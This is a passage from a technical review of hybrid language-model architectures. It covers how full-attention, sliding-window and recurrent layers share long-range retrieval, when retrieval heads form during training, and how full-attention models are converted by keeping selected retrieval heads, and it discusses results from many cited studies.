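More training reduces a difference between two architectures in the second term, but a difference in the first term remains unless the model's size changes. Ordinary loss was almost the same for all seven designs throughout training. Their LongPPL scores differed widely at first, with the 2,048-token window clearly worst, and then converged. By this measure, the choice of the more efficient layer mostly affects how long the model takes to develop long-context ability.

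The convergence at the largest size, 477 million parameters, is mostly a prediction. Qiao and colleagues trained only the full-attention model and the 128-token hybrid at that size to check the curves.

### Where distant information enters the model

Qiao and colleagues then tested which layers use distant text. In the 104-million-parameter models with the most training, they limited one kind of layer at a time to about 2,048 earlier tokens. Limiting the full-attention layers raised LongPPL sharply in every hybrid, but limiting the other layers barely changed it.

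The second half of this test had only one possible result for the sliding-window hybrids, because none of their windows is longer than 2,048 tokens. It is informative for the three recurrent hybrids, whose states could in principle hold information from much older text. Those states apparently hold little older information that the model needs, which agrees with the finding that Qwen3.5-4B works almost normally with a state rebuilt from the last 5% of a text.

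A probing experiment showed where the information arrives. The prompt hid one of eight numbers in 16,000 tokens of filler and asked for it. A linear probe then tried to read the number from the final token's residual stream after each layer, where guessing would score 12.5%. Layers 9, 11 and 13 have full attention in the hybrids:

| Model | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 |
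|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 16.5 | 47.7 | 95.3 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 89.6 |
| Window of 128 | 33.1 | 76.6 | 61.5 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 85.0 |
| Window of 512 | 28.3 | 86.2 | 78.6 | 87.3 | 81.4 | 75.6 |
| Window of 2,048 | 32.6 | 69.0 | 66.2 | 72.8 | 64.6 | 61.4 |
| Lightning Attention | 23.0 | 67.0 | 64.5 | 89.1 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Mamba-2 | 13.8 | 16.7 | 15.1 | 61.7 | 53.6 | 78.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 27.1 | 74.4 | 63.8 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 77.5 |

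In the hybrids, nearly every large rise in accuracy comes at a full-attention layer, and accuracy drops at layers 10 and 12 in all six. This is good evidence that full attention brings the number to the final token. The recurrent layers may still contribute, because a probe for the answer would not detect the query-building role that Zeng and colleagues found in Qwen3.5.

A high probe score also doesn't guarantee correct answers. The full-attention model had the highest peak probe score, 95.3%, but averaged 36% on needle tests, compared with 50% for the hybrid with 128-token windows, which had the same size and amount of training.

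### Why a long window delays retrieval heads

To see when retrieval heads form, Qiao and colleagues picked the two full-attention heads in each hybrid that put the most attention on the needle after 200 tokens of training per parameter, then traced these heads back through earlier checkpoints. In the hybrid with 2,048-token windows, the heads still spread their attention widely long after those in the other five hybrids had sharpened, and their weights settled later. This model also ended up with noticeably fewer heads that responded strongly to the needle. The researchers call the effect "Large-Window Laziness".

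Their explanation concerns the training signal. With L for the loss and o_i for a head's weighted average of values at position i, the gradient on one attention score is

```
∂L/∂s_ij = A_ij (v_j − o_i) · ∂L/∂o_i
```

The last factor is small when the rest of the model already predicts the next token. Suppose "fox lamp" appears twice, 1,500 tokens apart. At the second "fox", a sliding-window head with a 2,048-token window can find the earlier "lamp" without help from full attention. If it raises the probability of "lamp" from 1% to 90%, the gradient on that token's logit shrinks from −0.99 to −0.10, and the full-attention heads get about a tenth of the gradient for learning the same lookup. With a 512-token window, the sliding-window head can't reach the earlier "lamp", so the full-attention heads get the full gradient.

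The first factor, A_ij, makes this worse early in training. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 16,000 tokens gives each about 1/16,000 of its weight, so the gradient for attending to any one of them starts out tiny.

The argument also requires that most useful context lies within 2,048 tokens. Qiao and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly the logits of Llama-3.1-8B depend on a token d positions back. The dependence was still substantial between 512 and 2,048 tokens and flat beyond that. This is a rough proxy, because they took the gradient of the sum of all the logits, and that sum can change without changing the prediction if every logit shifts by the same amount.

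Gradients in their own models give more direct evidence. In new runs of 4,000 steps, the head that later became the retrieval head received almost no effective training for about the first 1,500 steps in the hybrid with a 2,048-token window. In the hybrids with shorter windows, its effective training started much earlier. Other heads in the 2,048-token model showed no such delay. At the batch size of their main runs, 1,500 steps would be about 1.6 billion tokens for the larger model, a short stretch of training by industrial standards.

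### When recurrent layers learn retrieval first

Recurrent layers can take the training signal in the same way. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained tiny hybrids to copy five digits across a gap of 64 or 8,192 spaces. Each hybrid had two Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) layers and two full-attention layers. They scored each layer by replacing its output with its output from a prompt containing a different digit, then measuring how far the model's preference for the right digit fell.

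The KDA layers came to do most of the retrieval. When the researchers froze them partway through training, the attention layers' scores rose at once, and the gradients in those layers gradually grew to about ten times their normal size. After unfreezing, the attention layers stayed ahead and extended their lead if the freeze had begun before about step 125; otherwise, the KDA layers took over retrieval again. A small early advantage can therefore determine which kind of layer does the retrieval.

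The task favours KDA because the gap contains only spaces and KDA's state has to hold only five digits. Even so, attention became dominant when long-gap examples far outnumbered short-gap ones.

Shen and colleagues then froze the KDA blocks for roughly the first tenth of ordinary language-model training. The table compares this with standard training on the same data:

| Hybrid | Recall tests, standard | Recall tests, frozen start | RULER, standard | RULER, frozen start |
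|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA, 180M | 10.4 | 14.1 | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| KDA, 510M | 30.5 | 34.7 | 25.3 | 29.4 |
| KDA, 1B | 36.5 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 36.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 400M | 17.3 | 32.1 | 12.3 | 25.4 |

Attention heads in the 510-million-parameter models were ranked by how much each relied on distant text, then masked in order, starting with the lowest-ranked. Retrieval in the standard model collapsed only when the last head was masked, so that model had one retrieval head. The model with the frozen start had three.

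This seems to conflict with Qiao and colleagues, who found that retrieval heads form quickly in recurrent hybrids. The recurrent layers in that study had small states and no convolutions, so they may have been too weak to compete. Training length also differs. Shen and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter, a level at which Qiao and colleagues' curves also predict large gaps between designs, while Olmo Hybrid was trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter. The benefit of freezing may shrink with longer training. Its effect on loss fell from 0.020 nats at 180 million parameters to 0.006 at a billion, but nobody has tested freezing at the scale of a released model.

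### The previous-token step moves to the cheaper layers

Long-range induction also needs a previous-token step, and the designs of several hybrids suggest that sliding-window or recurrent layers perform it. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*. Their prompts have the form "A B … C D … A", where B is the right answer and D is a distractor. They replaced a layer's output at B with its output from a prompt in which another token preceded B. This removes the information that A came before B, and the model's preference for B falls.

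They then restored only the original keys in the next full-attention layer. If the mark works by letting that layer find B, this should repair the damage:

| Model | Layer damaged | Share of the loss that restoring the keys recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 79M hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | recurrent | 98.9% |
| 79M hybrid with a 2-token window | sliding-window | 100.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | recurrent layer 18 | 98.3% |

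Restoring values or queries instead recovered much less. The induction circuit is therefore split across layer types, as seemed likely. A recurrent or sliding-window layer marks "lamp" with "fox", and a head in a full-attention layer matches and copies it. In Qwen3.5-4B the matching happens in layer 19. Zeng and colleagues found that layer 19 is also the first to retrieve the answer in the 9-billion-parameter version.

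The split also seems to help the induction circuit form. Among models with windows of 2 to 16 tokens, the one with the shortest window developed the previous-token step earliest, since it has little else to attend to. Recurrent hybrids developed both steps earlier than a full-attention model with the same training. All these models trained on texts of only 1,024 tokens, so the results show how quickly induction starts but not how far back in a text it can reach.

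In smaller controlled models, Cheng and colleagues saw the same competition between layers as Shen and colleagues. When they made the recurrent state retain more, the previous-token mark became weak because the recurrent layer now retrieved answers from its own state. Recall stayed high, so a recall score alone would not have revealed the change.

Part of the conflict arose because the short convolution had to serve both the recurrent state and the previous-token mark. Separating the two jobs strengthened the mark. In all six training runs of the larger models, starting some of the convolution's heads with a bias towards the previous token strengthened matching in the earlier attention layer. Perplexity did not clearly change. At 79 million parameters, the models became better at distant recall but worse at nearby recall.

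### Removing position encoding from the full-attention layers

If full attention does the retrieval, improving those layers should help more than improving the others. Qiao and colleagues tried this by removing the position encoding (NoPE) from the full-attention layers of the 128-token hybrid. They trained each model on about 100 billion tokens:

| Size with embeddings and text length | Test | Full attention | Hybrid | Hybrid with NoPE |
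|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22B, 16,000 tokens | Needle tests | 36.0 | 49.6 | 67.8 |
| | All of RULER | 25.1 | 35.3 | 44.8 |
| 0.66B, 16,000 tokens | Needle tests | 67.1 | 65.9 | 82.3 |
| | All of RULER | 47.2 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| 0.66B, 32,000 tokens | Needle tests | 62.6 | 60.2 | 70.4 |
| | All of RULER | 43.9 | 41.9 | 47.0 |

Scores on short texts stayed about the same. On LongBench, which uses more natural long documents, the larger hybrid's score rose only from 17.5 to 19.0 at 16,000 tokens.

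The gains were also uneven within RULER. At the larger size and 16,000 tokens, the score for finding several values under one key rose from 44 to 86, but the score for finding the most frequent words fell from 35 to 0.5. The frequent-words score fell in all three comparisons. NoPE suits looking something up by its content, whereas finding the most frequent words requires counting.

The hybrid with ordinary position encoding beat full attention by ten points on RULER at 0.22 billion parameters, but had no lead at 0.66 billion. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that results from models this small may not hold for large ones. They also list as a limitation that they trained on long texts from the start, while most developers begin with short ones.

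### How many full-attention layers a hybrid needs

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe and colleagues, 2024) included a hybrid with 8 billion parameters. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, a small fraction of attention layers was enough to close much of the recall gap between Mamba models and Transformers.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, using six kinds of recurrent layer and between three and 24 recurrent layers per full-attention layer. Scores on ordinary language benchmarks hardly changed with the ratio. RULER scores were between 0.1 and 0.35 without full attention, and rose to around 0.42, the level of a full-attention model, in most designs with a 3:1 ratio. They recommend ratios from 3:1 to 6:1.

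The recurrent layer that performed best alone did not always perform best in a hybrid. Gated DeltaNet was the best pure recurrent model at both 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, but in hybrids HGRN-2, which uses a simpler update, beat it at the smaller size and tied with it at the larger.

RetNet was an exception to the rise in recall, as its hybrids had near-zero recall even at a 3:1 ratio of recurrent to full-attention layers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to RetNet's constant decay, which can't protect older content. Lightning Attention uses the same kind of decay, yet Qiao and colleagues' Lightning hybrid caught up with the others. It had equal numbers of recurrent and full-attention layers and was trained on up to 1,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 77 for the 1.3-billion-parameter RetNet hybrids. RetNet's low recall could therefore be partly another delay,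 which longer training might overcome.

At Meta, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, compared ratios in models with about a billion parameters and 60 billion training tokens:

| Attention layers | Mamba-2 layers | Loss | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 2.750 | 52.0 |
| 7 | 7 | 2.725 | 54.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.733 | 54.0 |
| 2 | 11 | 2.735 | 53.3 |
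| 1 | 12 | 2.741 | 53.1 |
| 0 | 13 | 2.758 | 52.3 |

The preferred ratio of layer types is 1:1 for quality and about 1:5 when speed also matters. After training on 8,000-token texts, the hybrid with two attention layers passed needle tests up to about 12,000 tokens. A sliding-window hybrid with three full-attention layers and 13 local ones did poorly once the needle was outside the local layers' window, even though the full-attention layers could reach it.

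Qiao and colleagues found that their sliding-window hybrid with a 1:3 ratio did worse on LongPPL than the 1:1 version in small models, but the gap closed as the models grew. They suggest that a small model with few full-attention layers may not have enough heads available for retrieval.

### Where the full-attention layers go

Two hybrids with the same number of attention layers can differ greatly in recall. Bae and colleagues moved a single attention layer through a 13-layer model and found that loss was lowest with the layer in the middle and by far the highest with it near the front. Hybrids with several attention layers also did worse than either pure design when an attention layer came first.

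Bae and colleagues found that early attention layers attend almost evenly to all tokens, and suggest that this clashes with Mamba's local bias. The induction circuit offers another explanation. A head in the first layer has no previous-token marks to match, so a model whose only attention layer comes first can't form an ordinary induction head. (Shen and colleagues' hybrids begin with an attention layer, which may have made their standard models weaker than they needed to be.)

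*Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, links the placement of attention layers to the model's internal workings. In its 340-million-parameter hybrids, their placement determined whether a model could recall information from its context, while ordinary language-model scores barely changed.

For each model, the study built a grid of layers by token positions. Each cell gives a probe's accuracy at reading the recalled information from the residual stream at that point. In full-attention models, accuracy drops after the fact and rises again at the position where the model has to answer, so these models look up the fact when they answer. A model that carried the fact forward would show high accuracy at every position between the fact and the question.

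Hybrids can also show this pattern, depending on where their attention layer sits. The signal at the answer position appears abruptly at one layer in full-attention models and in hybrids that can recall, but not in hybrids that can't. In the small hybrids and in Olmo Hybrid 7B, a few attention heads cause this jump. Some of these heads can be found only by measuring what each head adds to the answer's logit, so a search based on attention patterns would undercount them.

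Results from synthetic tasks are less consistent about where attention layers work best. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) trained eight-layer models on associative recall, with zero to eight attention layers and five random seeds per setting. Hybrids beat both pure designs, and the answer became much easier to read after the first attention layer. But when a model had very few attention layers, they helped most among the first few layers, the opposite of Bae and colleagues' result. Early placement may have been less of a handicap here because the attention could not reach the whole sequence and the task needs little language processing before the lookup.

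Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, in *Retrievit*, also compare transformers, state-space models and hybrids on synthetic retrieval. In one of their two tasks, the model must find a short run of tokens in the input and reproduce it. Such tasks give researchers complete control over the training data, but they lack the easier local patterns found in ordinary text, where competition from those patterns seems to delay the formation of retrieval heads.

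### Mixing within a layer and changing the width of heads

A designer can also put full attention in some heads of every layer. Qiao and colleagues built a version of the 128-token hybrid this way, and it reached similar final scores to the version with separate layers but improved more slowly on LongPPL. Bae and colleagues ran half-sized attention and Mamba-2 parts side by side in two of 13 layers. At equal compute, this design had a lower loss than separate layers (2.709 versus 2.716), and both designs did well on needle tests. The two studies mixed different components, and Bae and colleagues had searched for the best way to combine the outputs, so their results don't show which layout is better.

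The number and width of heads matter as well. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* varied the full-attention heads in sliding-window hybrids with a 3:1 ratio while keeping the total width constant. These are averages over three runs with 0.6 billion parameters:

| Width of each head | Full-attention heads | Retrieval heads | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
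| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 35.5 |
| 512 | 24 | 6.3 | 41.2 |

The number of retrieval heads stayed roughly constant while their share rose from 7% to 26%. Designers therefore cannot assume that about one head in 20 will do retrieval in a hybrid, as in full-attention models. RULER scores varied a lot between runs, but at 3 billion parameters the model with the widest heads also scored 15 points higher than the one with the narrowest. Training loss differed little.

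### Delays that may become permanent

None of these matched experiments trained a model on much more than 100 billion tokens, and the number of retrieval heads can change long after that. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted them in 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2, a full-attention model. The count stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens, then climbed steeply to between 300 and 449. This was a single run, and its learning-rate schedule may have affected the timing, but it shows that a comparison at 100 billion tokens can miss most of the retrieval heads a model will eventually have.

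A delay in forming retrieval heads could have a permanent effect if pretraining ends too soon. Developers usually extend a model to long texts in a later, much shorter stage, and *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that this stage mainly strengthens existing retrieval heads. Of the top 30 heads, 24 were still in the top 30 after the first 20 billion tokens, and the list hardly changed after that. In the head-width study, nearly all the retrieval heads present after pretraining also remained after the long-context stage. But the models with the narrowest heads went from four retrieval heads to seven on average, so new ones can still form at this stage.

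It is also unclear whether Qiao and colleagues' 2,048-token hybrid fully recovers. After training on 1,000 tokens per parameter, its LongPPL was close to the others', but its peak in the probing experiment was still the lowest, at 72.8%. Training that hybrid and the 128-token one on trillions of tokens, and counting retrieval heads along the way, would show whether the difference disappears.

Some of the weakness of recurrent layers also comes from training. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) changed how models train and measured their loss on tokens they could predict from text at least 512 tokens earlier. With the combined changes, all four linear-attention designs did better than softmax attention with standard training, by 0.03 to 0.15 nats. But softmax attention improved by 0.37 nats with the same changes and stayed ahead.

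*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, also from ICML 2026, proves that even a huge number of extra linear-attention layers can't make up for missing full-attention layers on tasks where a model has to look up facts repeatedly and combine them internally. A hybrid with too few full-attention layers for such a task will fail however long it trains, unless it can write out the intermediate steps.

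## Converting full-attention models while keeping their retrieval heads

Training a hybrid from scratch is expensive, so many teams convert a full-attention model instead. Conversion also tests the findings about retrieval heads in practice. If a few heads do most of the exact long-range lookup, a model should still retrieve well when only those heads keep full attention and a more efficient mechanism replaces the rest. This mostly works when between 2% and 25% of the heads keep full attention, but the best results come after retraining, which makes it hard to tell how much the original heads contribute.

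### Ten heads out of 512

Bick and colleagues built their conversion method, retrieval-aware distillation, on their earlier finding that a few gather and aggregate heads do most of the retrieval. It has three steps:

1. Zero each head of the original model (the teacher) in turn, and measure accuracy at recalling a value from a list of key-value pairs. The heads whose removal hurts most rank highest.
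2. Keep the top heads with their original weights, and replace every other head with a recurrent head based on Mamba-2. The MLPs stay as they are.
3. Train the new model (the student) to reproduce the output of each teacher layer, then train it end to end to match the teacher's predictions.

The training used 12 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048. One teacher was Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers of 32 heads. The last column below averages five tasks that depend on retrieval, the four shown and one on predicting the last word of a passage:

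| Heads kept | Key-value recall | SWDE | MMLU | GSM8K | Share of teacher's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 39.2 | 25.1 | 49.2% |
| 5 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 40.3 | 30.0 | 88.3% |
| 10 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 42.1 | 34.4 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 95.8% |
| All 512, same training | 99.4 | 75.3 | 45.0 | 35.8 | 98.2% |
| Teacher | 99.3 | 78.6 | 46.0 | 33.1 | 100% |

Ten heads are 2% of the total. In a second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping ten of 336 heads recovered 96.4%. Scores on knowledge benchmarks stayed near the teacher's level even with no attention heads.

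The 95% figure is somewhat inflated because one of the five tasks is the test used to rank the heads. Without that task, keeping ten heads raises the Llama student from 66% to 93% of the teacher's average. This gain is still large but uneven. The score for extracting facts from web pages (SWDE) more than doubles, while the MMLU score recovers less than half of what it lost.

Bick and colleagues do not report a control that keeps ten random heads. They do compare their method with hybrids that keep full attention in four whole layers, or 128 heads. The middle column counts how many of the ten top-ranked heads are in those layers, numbered from 0:

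| Layers kept | Top-ten heads included | Share of teacher's average |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 10, 14 | 2 | 98.3% |
| 0, 5, 10, 15 | 4 | 97.8% |
| 0, 4, 8, 12 | 5 | 96.3% |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 | 1 | 92.9% |
| 1, 5, 9, 13 | 2 | 89.3% |

They attribute the differences to whether the chosen layers contain important heads, but these rows don't fit that explanation well. The best hybrid has only two of the top ten heads, and the worst includes the highest-ranked head. The ten heads therefore seem to be sufficient but not necessary. If a student keeps enough other attention heads, training can apparently teach some of them to retrieve.

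### Why the recurrent state could shrink

Each recurrent head in the student starts with a state of 64 by 64 numbers. A model without attention needs a large state to limit interference between stored pairs. Once attention heads can look up the facts, the recurrent heads may need only a smaller state for their other work.

Bick and colleagues tested this by keeping the top 20 attention heads and narrowing the state:

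| State width | Key-value recall | Retrieval tasks, share of teacher | Knowledge tasks, share of teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.3 | 95.8% | 101.9% |
| 16 | 95.4 | 92.1% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 90.0 | 90.0% | 102.1% |
| 4 | 72.6 | 81.0% | 101.0% |

Shrinking the recurrent heads' state eightfold left knowledge intact but lowered retrieval scores by about six points, so the recurrent heads must still contribute something to retrieval. Ablating the student's heads one at a time supports this, since recall fell below 70% for 11 of the 20 attention heads and also for five of the 492 recurrent ones. Removing one of those five, in layer 9, reduced recall to 1.6%. That head might store facts, help an attention head form its query, or just put tokens into a form that later layers need.

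By the paper's calculation, the small-state hybrid needs 11 MB of memory at 4,096 tokens, compared with 36 MB for a hybrid with four full-attention layers and 134 MB for the teacher. But this calculation assumes ten attention heads, and the small-state hybrid kept 20 in the accuracy tests. By the same formula, 20 heads would need about 21 MB.

### Choosing heads by patching

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, converted Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 heads. They ranked the heads by activation patching instead of ablation. Each pair of prompts hid a different number in the same text. With m for the model's preference for the first prompt's number over the second's, in logits, the effect of head h is

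```
effect(h) = (m_first − m_patched) / (m_first − m_second)
```

where m_patched comes from running the first prompt with head h's output taken from the second. They held the outputs of later attention layers fixed, so backup heads could not hide the damage. Path patching then identified earlier heads that feed the important ones. The final score takes the larger of a head's two effects, favours heads that matter on several needle tests, and gives equal weight to a similar score for general ability.

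Only 29 of the 448 heads (6.5%) had an effect of at least 1% on retrieval, close to the 3–6% that Wu and colleagues found with attention-based scores. These heads are scattered over many layers, so keeping full attention in whole layers would also keep it in heads that matter little for retrieval.

The other heads become Gated DeltaNet heads in the same layers. This creates a problem of scale, because a single matrix has to combine the outputs of both kinds of head. In the last ten layers, the DeltaNet outputs were up to 6.2 times as large as the attention outputs. Tan and colleagues therefore divide each head's output O_h by its root mean square and multiply it by a learned number:

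```
rescaled output = γ_h × O_h / RMS(O_h)
```

On texts of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens, accuracy at finding a single needle was 71.4% without rescaling, 81.7% with only the division, and 87.5% with both steps. On texts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens with several needles, however, results were slightly better without rescaling.

They also ran the control missing from the Llama study. Each model below kept a quarter of its heads and trained on about 2.3 billion tokens:

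| Heads kept | One needle, 16,000–32,000 tokens | One needle, 64,000–256,000 tokens | Several needles, 16,000–32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from the whole model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 16.6 |
| Random, four per layer | 87.1 | 65.3 | 27.7 |
| Top four in each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 35.1 |
| Top quarter of the whole model | 98.7 | 81.7 | 38.4 |

This is good evidence that the ranking finds heads that matter. But the model with four random heads per layer still found a single needle 87% of the time, even though a random choice would include only about seven of the 29 critical heads on average. As in the Llama students, training seems to have moved some of the retrieval to other heads.

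### Seven to one against three to one

Tan and colleagues then raised the ratio of DeltaNet heads to full-attention heads from 3:1 to 7:1, which leaves 56 full-attention heads. Taking the 56 highest-ranked heads left many layers with none, and accuracy on one needle in the longest texts fell to 58%. Requiring at least one in every layer raised it to 81%. They compared this version with a hybrid that keeps full attention in a quarter of its layers:

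| Test | Whole layers, 3:1 | Separate heads, 7:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Needle tests, 16,000 tokens | 60.5 | 59.6 |
| Needle tests, 32,000 tokens | 53.4 | 55.9 |
| Needle tests, 256,000 tokens | 49.7 | 47.6 |
| Needle tests, average over five lengths | 55.6 | 54.3 |
| Hard reasoning | 19.8 | 29.5 |

The head-level hybrid has half the layer-wise model's share of full attention, but it retrieves about as well and reasons better. However, the two models also use different recurrent layers. The layer-wise model uses Lightning Attention, and its accuracy on one needle in the longest texts was 85%, compared with 7% when it used Gated DeltaNet instead. Much of the apparent effect of the layout could therefore depend on which recurrent layer suits it.

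Keeping full attention in fewer heads also doesn't shrink the KV cache in proportion. The 3:1 head-level hybrid needs 35% of the original cache, not 25%, probably because pairs of heads in Qwen3 share keys and values, and the model has to store a pair's keys and values if either head keeps full attention.

### Choosing what to give a sliding window

A sliding window is a simpler replacement because it needs no new weights, so researchers can convert a model and test it before any retraining. Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026), in *BOSCH*, did this with Qwen3 models and a 1,024-token window. Their method searches for a good combination of heads by trying conversions and measuring accuracy on needle tests. The original 8-billion-parameter model scored 99.1 on such tests. After conversion it scored:

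| What gets a window | Half converted | Three quarters | Seven eighths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers, interleaved | 19.0 | 12.7 | 12.6 |
| Heads, by the best fixed ranking | 89.3 | 64.9 | 33.9 |
| Heads, by search | 90.3 | 72.7 | 42.5 |

Converting whole layers destroys retrieval because some of the heads in those layers perform it. On LongBench, though, the interleaved layers scored 34.2 at the halfway mark, nearly the same as the best fixed ranking of heads (34.7). The search reached 41.8, still far below the original model's 57.1. Choosing individual heads helps most on the kind of test that people use to find retrieval heads.

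Ghaddar and colleagues argue that a fixed ranking fails because a head's role can change once other heads have lost their long-range access. Their evidence is that the search converts some heads at a conversion ratio of one half but keeps them at higher ratios. This could also happen without any change of role if two heads can do the same job, since the search has to keep only one of them and may keep a different one each time.

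Keeping full attention in whole layers can still work if the layers are chosen well. In *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation* (2026), a paper produced mostly by an automated research system, Tang, Hu and colleagues gave every layer of Qwen3-4B a 2,048-token window. They then restored full attention in one layer at a time and measured how much the loss on the answer fell. Keeping full attention in the best nine of the 36 layers gave a score of 64.6% on a test of memory for long conversations, compared with 54.2% for evenly spaced layers and 73.0% for the original model. But the windows applied only while the model read the prompt. Every layer had full attention while the model wrote the answer, so the ranking doesn't show which layers retrieve facts at that stage.

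*Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) points out that scoring layers one at a time also ignores how they depend on each other, so its method selects them jointly. In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored layers through a short period of training on generic text. This worked better than spacing the full-attention layers evenly or selecting them with specialised diagnostic data, which suggests that a retrieval test misses some of what full-attention layers do.

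Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) made the mildest conversion, in *Full Attention Strikes Back*. They kept about 15% of the heads in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as retrieval heads and limited the rest to the first four tokens and an 8,192-token window. After a few hundred training steps, the model averaged 85.5 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, compared with 86.2 before conversion. Keeping 30% of the heads brought no improvement. Keeping 10% lowered a multi-needle score only from 98.8 to 97.4, but lowered a mathematics score from 88.2 to 79.3. The larger drop in mathematics would make sense if retrieval heads also attend to earlier steps of a long solution, as Wu and colleagues' masking experiments suggested.

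The replaced heads may not need a recurrent state. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) compares converted models and finds that sliding-window attention that also covers the first tokens matches or beats most linear-attention conversions on short tasks and does much better on long ones. Some linear-attention conversions also include a small window, which may account for part of their performance.

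### Whether retrieval heads stay the same

All these methods choose their heads once, before the model is in use. Zhou and colleagues justify this by reporting that head behaviour is highly stable across documents, so one long text is enough to classify every head. But in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the active heads change from one generated token to the next.

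The two groups measured different things:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The same passage at both ends of a long document | A random string hidden in a long text |
| Score | Attention from the second copy to the first, averaged over its tokens | 1 if the strongest attention is on the needle token being generated, otherwise 0 |
| Comparison | Between documents | Between tokens of one answer |

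Suppose head A puts 60% of its attention on the needle at odd-numbered tokens and 20% at even-numbered ones, and head B does the reverse. Both heads put the rest of their attention on the start marker. Over an even number of tokens, each head averages 40% in every document, so both are perfectly stable by the first method. By the second method, the set of retrieval heads changes completely at every token. Both findings can therefore be true of the same model.

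In Llama-3.1-8B, Lin and colleagues found an average of about 13 active heads per token, and 238 of the 1,024 heads were active at least once. They measured the overlap between two sets of heads as the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.28 between the active heads of neighbouring tokens, and 0.35 between the active heads and a fixed list of the 20 best retrieval heads.

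The heads are less changeable than these numbers suggest. With 13 active heads and a list of 20, the overlap would be only 0.65 even if every active head were on the list. An overlap of 0.35 means that roughly two thirds of them were. When Lin and colleagues extended the list to 100 heads, the overlap fell to 0.12, which they take as evidence against a slightly larger fixed pool. But the highest possible overlap with a list of 100 is 0.13, so nearly all the active heads must have been on it. The active heads seem to vary within a pool of about a tenth of the model's heads.

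Their masking experiment is stronger evidence. At each token, they ran the model once to find the active heads, masked them, and ran it again. Retrieval failed almost completely, while masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list did less damage. As they masked more of the active heads, other heads from the fixed list became active but did not restore accuracy. Masking the currently active heads also did the most damage on questions that require combining several facts. Part of the difference comes from the method, which picks exactly the heads that are copying the current token and can mask more of them when more are active.

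When converting a model, the safest choice is to keep every head that matters at some point, not only those with the highest average scores. Tan and colleagues found mostly the same critical heads across tests with hidden numbers, but the set changed when the needle was a long random identifier, so the calibration text also affects which heads are identified. A budget of 15% or 25% of heads could cover most of those that matter at different points. The Llama student's ten heads probably could not, which suggests that training concentrated retrieval in fewer heads than the teacher used.

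### Inherited heads and retrained heads

A successful conversion shows that the kept heads are enough once the rest of the model has adapted to them, but not that they still work as they did before. Both distillation methods train the whole model in their last stages, including the kept heads, and Tan and colleagues also remove those heads' position encoding and add an output gate. Bick and colleagues report that the kept heads' attention maps still show the gather and aggregate patterns. Freezing the kept heads during training would be a stricter test of whether the original versions are enough.

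Conversion also doesn't show that a hybrid trained from scratch would develop the same heads. A converted model inherits its MLPs, embeddings and remaining heads from a model trained with full attention throughout. Qiao and colleagues found that, in hybrids trained from scratch, changing only the window size affected when retrieval heads formed and how many there were.

For a direct comparison, researchers could train a new model from random weights using the student's layout, with 20 attention heads in the same 11 layers. If ablation again revealed about 11 critical attention heads at similar depths, the layout would be enough to produce that arrangement. If retrieval were weak or spread differently, the converted model's retrieval heads would be largely inherited from the original full-attention model.
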